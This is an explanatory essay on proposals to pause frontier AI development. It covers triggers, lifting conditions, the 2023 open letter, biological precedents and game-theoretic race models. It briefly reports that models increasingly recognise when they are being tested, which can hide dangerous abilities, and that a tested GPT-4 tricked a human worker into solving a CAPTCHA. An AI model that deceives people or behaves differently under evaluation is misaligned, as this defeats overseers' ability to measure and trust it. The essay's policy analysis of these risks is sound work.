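# Pausing AI development: what evidence or level of risk would justify it, and how campaigners and lab employees have defined the trigger

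## What a pause is and what its trigger has to specify

An AI pause is a temporary stop to the training of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) or to another specified part of their development. The best-known call for one is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Campaigners, researchers and AI company staff have since proposed many other stops and slowdowns, but they disagree about the trigger, the condition that should start one. Which triggers make sense depends on how developers make these models.

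### The steps a pause could stop

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, a model processes billions or trillions of these examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside its network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but little refinement. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a correct sum or working code. They alternate this training with testing until they are satisfied with the results. Then they add a chat interface, filters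 and tools, release the system inside the company or to customers, and continue to monitor and update it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pre-training is the obvious thing to stop, because it is slow, expensive and dependent on huge numbers of chips. Its size is also simple to measure by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The 2023 signatories wanted to pause only training and wrote that they did not want "a pause on AI development in general". But Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer during use. A developer that stopped only its pre-training runs could therefore keep improving its existing base models.

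Later proposals therefore go further. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, defines a full pause as no improvement in frontier capabilities, including those of models that only a company's staff can use. Governments could enforce this by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The forecasting group concedes that companies could still stockpile training data for later and keep making existing models cheaper to run.

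*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The agreement would also restrict some research on algorithms, but people could keep using existing AI. The research restrictions matter because a compute limit alone does not stop progress. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that fit under his own preferred limit.

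### Pacing, bans and delayed releases

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier progress without necessarily stopping it. AI Futures Project suggests, for instance, that companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves about 5% for making models more capable. Raising the customers' share to 100% would turn the same rule into a pause, so pacing and pausing differ partly in degree.

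The line between pacing and pausing is sharper in politics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for pacing and wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Some people want only to have a way to slow down ready for use. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised a 2026 letter from AI company staff for separating the groundwork for a future intervention from a demand to intervene now.

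A permanent ban has no condition for ending it, and few proposals with strong names are permanent bans. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a "prohibition" on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its signatories would lift the prohibition given broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, so it is an open-ended pause on one kind of system. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) also asks for a pause, but adds that nobody should ever train such systems if the problem of controlling them turns out to be unsolvable.

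Holding back a release is a much smaller step. The model already exists, and its developer can go on training the next one, possibly with the unreleased model's help. A chart of code output in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks separate dates for when staff gained access to Claude Mythos Preview and when it was released to others. PauseAI wants an international agency to approve training runs and deployments separately, so a developer with permission to train a model would still need permission to deploy it.

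Pauses also differ in who stops. One developer can pause unilaterally, and this has happened. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a breach at the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed a delay to training at Anthropic in November. A coordinated pause needs several developers or states to stop together. In its essay, Anthropic says that a company can begin a unilateral pause at once, but that this mostly changes who is in front. It says a coordinated pause would do more, but would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. That is difficult because a training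 run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and rivals have strong reasons to keep going.

### Trigger, lifting condition and adjudicator

In the same essay, published in June 2026, the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Anthropic did not answer these questions itself. A commentary from the National University of Singapore (NUS) pointed to this gap and asked what safety research would have to achieve before development could resume, and who would verify it. The commentary argued that a pause without exit criteria is only a deferral.

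Company policies are often vague about what would trigger a pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives 25% on this criterion to a company that had promised to "pause development when necessary", because the company never settled in advance what would make a pause necessary. That leaves the decision to be argued out when the company has the most to lose by stopping.

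Lifting conditions have had less attention than triggers, and Finke's paper is the fullest treatment. He reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that sets criteria for ending the treaty entirely once it has achieved its purpose. His main difficulty is a trade-off between accuracy (whether the condition tracks if AI has become safe to develop) and verifiability (whether everyone can agree that the condition has been met). A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but the date has no connection to the danger, and companies can use the wait to prepare for rapid development afterwards. Expert agreement that safety research has advanced far enough would track the danger better but be harder to establish. A period without AI accidents would be a compromise, but someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause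 an accident, and good behaviour by restricted systems is weak evidence about unrestricted ones. Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute, during which a new organisation would work out the lifting conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

Somebody then has to decide whether the conditions hold. This could be the company itself, outside auditors, a national government or an international body. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted OpenAI's position that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on extinction risks, proposes a treaty under which a pause would follow if AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. This names both a judge and a trigger, but the institutes would still have to decide largely for themselves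 what counts as "unacceptable". Finke expects states to resist giving up the decision, since an expert council might weigh unemployment against rogue AI quite differently from the governments that would have to follow its ruling.

### Kinds of trigger

A threshold for training compute or model size is the easiest trigger to apply. PauseAI would restrict any model with more than 10^12 parameters (weights), more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours compute because it is objective and lets regulators act before a dangerous ability appears. The paper also notes that compute is only an indirect measure of danger, and that a threshold goes out of date as developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. It proposes that experts regularly revise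 the threshold using tests of what models can do.

Many proposals use such tests as the trigger. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, in hacking or biology for example, at which a developer must add safeguards or halt. This kind of trigger is more closely tied to the dangers people fear. But Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger because the tests miss unknown ways of failing. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can escape notice.

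Missing evidence of safety is a different condition, although the same tests may inform it. Under this condition, work stops unless the developer can make a good enough safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies have already applied something like this condition to safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would.

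An incident, such as the breach that led OpenAI to stop training, is harder to dismiss than a test score. But using an incident as the trigger means waiting until something has gone wrong, which is tolerable only if the early incidents are small.

Others would base the trigger on an estimated probability of catastrophe. AI Futures Project gives the example of limiting each company to a 1% existential risk per month, as estimated by outside assessors. This probability matters most directly but is the hardest to measure. The group also treats the automation of AI research as a trigger, because AI that builds its successors could leave less time to notice any of the other warnings. It would start aggressive pacing at about the point where companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than give up AI.

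The last kind of trigger is a lack of scientific consensus or public support, as in the October 2025 statement. This trigger also sets when the prohibition ends, because it is lifted once both exist. Missing evidence of safety works the same way. A compute line or an incident can start a pause but doesn't determine when it should end, so anyone who proposes one has to supply a separate condition for ending the pause.

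### Too early, too late, and who has to prove what

Any trigger can cause a pause too early, stopping work that would have done no serious harm, or too late, after the harm is done or can no longer be prevented. Policymakers face a version of this problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable.

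Pausing too early could delay medicines that would save lives. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, counts such delays among the harms of going slowly. He also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Scher and colleagues give more weight to the risk of pausing too late. They argue that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system and that a limit set too high could be disastrous, so they set theirs conservatively. AI Futures Project points out that a pause could also come too late because, by the time everyone agrees a milestone has passed, more dangerous ones may have passed too.

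In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a model called Heron and wants to train it further. It gives 40 volunteers with no background in biology a set of harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a pathogen, and lets half of them use Heron. Those with Heron complete four tasks in ten on average and the others complete three, but with so few people the gap could be chance. The company can carry on under a rule that training stops once someone shows that Heron helps novices, but must stop under a rule that training continues only once the company shows that it doesn't. The second rule has triggered a pause too early if Heron is harmless, while the first will trigger one too late, or never, if the gap is real. A regulator that capped training at 10^25 FLOP would not have needed the volunteers. If Heron had required three times that much, the cap would have prevented the company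 from finishing its original training.

A pause trigger can require proof of danger before work stops or proof of safety before it continues, and the two rules lead to different outcomes when the evidence is inconclusive. Requiring proof of danger puts the burden on whoever wants to stop, such as a regulator, campaigner or worried employee, and the company keeps working in the meantime. The company also holds most of the evidence, which is one reason AI Futures Project wants outside assessors to have the same access as employees. Requiring proof of safety puts the burden on the developer, who must pay for a larger study and wait for its result. The 2023 open letter took this approach when it asked for safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

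That standard may be impossible to meet. Finke notes that many people in AI development consider provably safe systems intractable. If they are right, a pause that can end only with proof of safety is a ban in practice. PauseAI accepts that outcome. Someone who does not accept it can ask for a safety case that meets a lower standard, but then has to state how much risk is acceptable.

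## The 2023 call to stop at GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute dated its open letter 22 March. The institute wanted its pause of at least six months to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If companies could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. A few days later, the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people could keep using existing products.

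Companies and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Researchers would make existing models more accurate, robust and easier to interpret. Governments would set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, decide who is liable for harm and pay for safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) turned this list into seven recommendations. One would require companies to complete a risk assessment before using large amounts of specialised computing power.

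In the same brief, the institute asked laboratories to stop until they had protocols that met the "reasonable doubt" standard. It conceded in the FAQs that the necessary coordination would take longer than six months. So six months was a minimum, and the pause would end when the protocols met the standard. The institute left unnamed outside experts to judge whether they did.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, according to Fortune (2023), and the institute now counts 31,810 signatures. The signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute. Someone had maliciously added some false names before publication. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies would have had to stop, did not sign.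 That May, however, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Goudarzi, 2023).

### Why March 2023

The institute based its argument for acting immediately partly on a statement by OpenAI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published the month before, the company had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the leading developers to agree to limit how fast they increased training compute. The institute quoted this and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

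OpenAI had conceded less than this reply suggests. It had talked about slowing the growth in compute but had not offered to halt. It also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, but none existed, so there was no agreed test to apply to GPT-4.

The institute also argued that the newest models were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, that companies were racing to build better ones, and that nobody could reliably understand or control the results. The FAQs add three cases of harm or possible harm. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could propose biochemical weapons instead. Testers had prompted GPT-4 into tricking a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. A man had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot that the institute called a "GPT clone". These cases show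 that AI can be dangerous, but they are weak support for setting the limit at GPT-4, because the pause would not have applied to any of the three systems.

The trigger makes more sense as a lack of evidence of safety, since the signatories believed no developer had good reason to think the risks were manageable. GPT-4 became the line because it was the most capable model when the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter, not because anyone had measured a danger that began just above it.

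### Measuring "more powerful than GPT-4"

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Altman similarly complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The threshold was hard to apply because developers find out how powerful a model is by testing it, which they can do only after at least some of the training that the pause was meant to prevent.

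In the FAQs, the institute proposed training compute as a stand-in, since a developer can calculate it before training starts. But OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so rivals would not have known exactly what the limit was. The research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the probable hardware and length of training, and rates the estimate as low-precision. For many other models, Epoch can estimate compute only from test scores. When it tried that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

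Even exact compute figures would not reliably show how capable a model is. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-4, though the two estimates are too rough to be sure which model used more. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale. The difference in compute is much clearer for Qwen2-72B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released later in 2024. It used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4, and has the same score as GPT-4 on the index. Within about 15 months, a limit set at GPT-4's compute would therefore have permitted models well above GPT-4's ability.

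Developers can also improve a model without making it bigger. In April 2023 Altman said he thought the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would "make them better in other ways", according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates the company's first convincing results with reasoning models to mid-2023, when the pause would have been in force. Developers use post-training to teach these models to work through a problem in writing before they answer, so a limit on new pre-training runs could have missed one of the biggest advances of the period. A broader limit would have covered this work, but might also have delayed chain-of-thought monitoring, a safety method that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted aims. Pachocki writes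 that OpenAI saw the method's potential while it was developing these models.

Later work on regulation gives compute a smaller role. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it is the best available first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny, but that it should not determine by itself what safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further and concludes that regulators should not use compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is how the 2023 pause would have used it.

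The GPT-4 limit also raised a question of fairness. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post, objects that it would stop OpenAI from advancing while its competitors caught up, including some that employed signatories. The institute answered a similar worry about other countries by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That guess looks right, since GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But a pause that continued until the protocols were ready could easily have outlasted that lead.

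### The precedents from biology

The signatories wrote that society had paused dangerous technologies before. Their footnote lists human cloning, changes to human DNA that children would inherit, gain-of-function research and eugenics. Most of these are poor models for a temporary stop, because the objections are largely moral and better safety protocols would not remove them. Gain-of-function research is a closer model. In the FAQs, the institute added another precedent, the halt to recombinant DNA experiments that ended with the Asilomar conference of 1975.

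Recombinant DNA techniques join genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off after colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off from giving bacteria genes for toxins or for new resistance to antibiotics, and from joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Nothing had gone wrong yet, and they were acting on a plausible danger that nobody had measured.

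The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar, in California, agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk, including more secure laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested the early fears had been too great.

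Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, and the disputed kind makes it deadlier or better at spreading. The argument became public in 2011, after two groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. The US government acted only in October 2014, after a summer of accidents in its own laboratories. Dozens of workers might have been exposed to live anthrax, and staff had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The government stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked researchers it had already funded to stop voluntarily. It said the pause would last until it adopted a new policy. An advisory board studied the risks and benefits, and in December 2017 the government resumed funding under a procedure for reviewing the riskiest proposals one by one.

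These cases support part of the institute's argument. Scientists stopped promising work before anyone had proved it harmful, used the time to write rules, and then resumed. Asilomar's graded precautions resemble the safety protocols the institute wanted. But writing rules can take a long time, since the gain-of-function pause took more than three years to produce a review procedure for a small field.

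The 2023 call was less like the earlier pauses in who had to stop. Berg's co-signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique, so the signatories were asking their peers to join a pause they had already begun. No company yet sold products made this way. In 2014 the government could pause research by withholding its own money. The leading AI companies used private money, were competing for customers and had not joined the call. Biologists could also tell from an experiment's plan whether the moratorium covered it, and they had some idea of how to contain a microbe. AI developers had no clear definition of the work to be paused and no agreed method of containment.

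Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the comparison again that September. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, objected that testing a system for safety means building it first. Tegmark replied that biologists may study dangerous viruses only under strict oversight, if at all. Albergotti answered that a laboratory leak had killed many people anyway, apparently meaning COVID-19, whose origin is disputed. Tegmark took this as a reason for stronger rules and pointed out that the United States had none for AI.

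### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for far too little. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but would not bring a solution within reach. He argued that an AI much smarter than people would kill everyone unless its makers had learned how to make it care about them, which nobody knew how to do. Engineers normally learn from failures, but he argued that nobody would survive this one. Because the field had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, he thought solving the safety problem could easily take 30 years. He also thought a laboratory might cross the critical level without noticing.

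Yudkowsky therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would track every specialised AI chip sold and cap training compute. They would lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient, which deals with the problem that Qwen2-72B illustrates. They would also have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. In notes added over the next two days, he denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and offered Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

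Even these measures may be justified if carrying on would probably lead to extinction, but someone who thinks extinction is merely possible has much less reason to risk a war. OpenAI and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how people learn to make AI safe. OpenAI had argued in February that releasing weaker systems gradually would reduce the number of situations with only one chance to get things right, and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Yudkowsky's case depends on the lessons from weak systems failing once a system is smarter than its makers, which nobody could test in 2023 because no such system existed.

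The signatories had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that warned of the harms of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote that paper, objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted people from what companies were already doing. Their examples were exploited workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products do.

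The institute replied that work on present and future harms can go together, and its letter did ask for liability rules and ways to label synthetic media. Gebru and colleagues welcomed the labelling, so their complaint that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was too strong. Their criticism of the pause was stronger, because it would have stopped only models that did not exist yet, while the harms they described came from systems already in use. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work the signatories had cited, told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen threats such as nuclear war. If she is right, a threshold based on a model's power would miss some of the catastrophic risk as well as present harms.

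Some people saw no good evidence of catastrophic danger. Mitchell accused the institute of "treating a lot of questionable ideas as a given". Its staff answered in the FAQs that they might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but that the consequences would be profound if they were right. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. In its policy brief, the institute also cited a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI experts, nearly half of whom gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, on the level of human extinction.

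The survey shows that the worry was common among specialists, but it only records their opinions and gives no reason to draw the line at GPT-4 in particular. Hendrycks's point is reasonable, but people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any powerful technology, so his point cannot justify stopping one without some estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

### What happened after the letter

No laboratory announced a pause in response. In *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023), the Future of Life Institute wrote that it saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" by the end of May. Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time", so a pause might not have set the leading company back much at first. Others were hurrying to catch up. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, within the proposed six-month pause. Epoch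 estimates that xAI's Grok-3 model, released in 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about 22 times as much as GPT-4.

Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to be able to say that AI was moving too fast without being called Luddites. He thought the letter was a great success by that measure, citing Senate hearings and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. The letter probably helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were drawing attention to AI at the same time. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, was less satisfied. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), he complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", since no new laws had passed.

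Governments did more over the following months. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, lists a US executive order that made developers share safety test results, a declaration on AI safety by 28 countries at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. Aguirre adds that AI companies sped up in the meantime. The executive order, since revoked, and the AI Act both used thresholds for training compute, much as the institute had suggested. But developers whose models crossed them faced extra duties and could keep training. The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP, about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. By mid-2025, Epoch had found 33 models that had probably reached the threshold.

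GPT-4, the model at which the signatories wanted to stop, is now far behind the best models. It scores 122 on the capabilities index, against 173 for the best model, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*. It answers 36% of the questions correctly on a hard science test where the best score is 97%. The evaluation group METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete about half the time, based on how long each task would take a skilled person. GPT-4 manages tasks of about five and a half minutes, and the best model manages tasks of nearly seventeen and a half hours, roughly 195 times as long. About three-quarters of the 248 models that Epoch tracks now rank above GPT-4.

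## Whether a pause helps or harms in a race

The most common reason people give for rejecting a pause is race dynamics, the pressure on each developer or country to keep going because rivals will. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the world may get the same AI a little later from less careful developers. This worry and some of the replies to it are older than the 2023 open letter.

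Three months before the letter, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, wrote an influential reply, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She complained that people who feared extinction from AI would attempt extraordinarily hard technical work to make it safe, yet dismissed slowing it down as too ambitious. She used "slowing down" to mean reducing the general speed of progress, moving effort from riskier to safer work, or halting some kinds of system until people could be confident in them.

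Grace argued that such restraint is common. Worries about safety or ethics have held back nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. Many countries avoid editing babies' genes even though they haven't explicitly agreed to, and China imprisoned a scientist who did it. She concluded that coordination doesn't always require a treaty, because people also hold back when they think something is bad for them or when others would condemn it. She thought, tentatively, that slowing AI down was probably a good idea and at least deserved serious thought.

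In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, held a debate on whether to push for a pause. *Debate series* lists eleven participants, including staff of AI Impacts, Epoch AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his summary, *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) reported that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but that the organisers could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause.

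Some participants preferred to delay a pause until just before AI became dangerous, then hold it for as long as the leading developers' head start allowed. Alexander calls this a "surgical pause". David Manheim wanted restrictions that would last until regulators could check new models. Rob Bensinger argued in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* for a long, multilateral pause, because nobody knew how to make smarter-than-human AI safe and there would be little time to learn once it existed. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, an AI research group, opposed all of these in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She thought governments would probably fail to agree on a global pause, and that enforcing one would be dangerous.

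### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs each choose whether to pause or continue. If both pause, each gets 3 points. If one continues alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both continue, each gets 2. Whatever its rival does, a lab gets one more point by continuing, so both continue, although both would be better off if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in July 2026 Axios described the American labs as being in one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a similar game between the United States and China. Root finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth but that the two countries would end up sabotaging each other.

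These payoffs leave out the danger that makes people want a pause. Suppose that if one or both labs continue, there is a probability q of a disaster in which each lab loses L points, so each lab's expected loss is qL. A lab whose rival has paused now gets 3 by pausing and 4 − qL by continuing, so pausing is better once qL is more than 1. But a lab whose rival continues gets 1 − qL by pausing and 2 − qL by continuing. Continuing is still better by one point, however large qL is, because the rival has already exposed both labs to the danger.

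With a 10% chance of a disaster that costs 20 points, for example, qL is 2:

| Situation | Both pause | One continues alone | Both continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared danger | 3 each | 4 for the lab that continues, 1 for the lab that pauses | 2 each |
| Shared danger, qL = 2 | 3 each | 2 for the lab that continues, −1 for the lab that pauses | 0 each |
| Shared danger and an expected penalty of 1.5 for continuing | 3 each | 0.5 for the lab that continues, −1 for the lab that pauses | −1.5 each |

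In the second row, the danger is great enough that neither lab would leave a joint pause, but neither would stop alone while the other continued. A lab always gives up one point by pausing, and it avoids the loss qL only if its rival pauses too. It should therefore pause if it thinks its rival's chance of pausing is more than 1/qL, which is 50% when qL is 2 and 25% when qL is 4. The greater the danger, the less confident a lab needs to be that its rival will pause, but a lab that is sure its rival will continue has no reason to stop.

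Grace described a game with the same two stable outcomes in 2022. A player who builds AI loses 1 point, a lone builder takes 10 from the other player, and building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, in which case both players lose 10. Each player does best by copying the other, and with these payoffs that is true whenever the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below that range, building is better whatever the other player does, and above it, holding back is always better because a disaster would probably destroy the builder's gains too. The two-lab game has no upper limit because it assumes that a lab keeps the advantage of continuing even after a disaster, which is unrealistic if the disaster is extinction.

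Several later analyses also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma". They argue that if superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing assume, racing also raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of their 2026 paper, Roussel and colleagues find that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest under certain conditions, but they leave open whether those conditions hold now. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) points out that the label fits only if continuing is better whatever the other side does.

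We can't tell which game AI companies are in from the fact that they are racing, because two labs that expect each other to continue will race in either game. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the related point that people can race hard even when going fast isn't clearly good for them.

The labs may also disagree about q. Belrose put the risk of catastrophe from a failure to control AI at 1–2%, while Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. If the loss from a disaster, L, is 20 points, qL is at most 0.4 on Belrose's estimate and 4 on Alexander's. A lab that agreed with Belrose would continue even if its rival had paused. A lab that agreed with Alexander would be willing to join a pause unless it knew its rival agreed with Belrose. So a joint pause can fail because one lab is unconvinced of the danger, even if the other is right about it.

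Verification, or checking that each side is keeping an agreement, reduces the need for trust. If inspectors report every month, a lab that pauses in good faith risks pausing alone for about a month rather than a year. It can also promise to stop only as long as its rival does. Penalties change the payoffs. If inspectors catch half of all violations and the penalty is 3 points, the expected penalty is 1.5 points. This exceeds the one point a lab gains by continuing, so pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, as the last row of the table shows. Pausing would also become the better choice for the lab that agreed with Belrose. But the penalty works only if inspectors can find violations, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable?*, treat enforcement as dependent on detecting hidden computing capacity.

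### More teams and more information

In practice there are more than two developers, and each also decides how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models this kind of race. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

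They then worked out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity therefore lead to less safety. A higher µ leads to more safety, because winning then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

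When µ is 2 and e is 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams makes disaster more likely in all three columns, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If µ is 10, the risk of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

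More surprisingly, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If they know everyone's capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows, which is very few when the lead is small. If each team knows only its own capability, it takes fewer precautions when that capability is low. Which of these two cases is more dangerous depends on the model's parameters. When enmity and µ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own.

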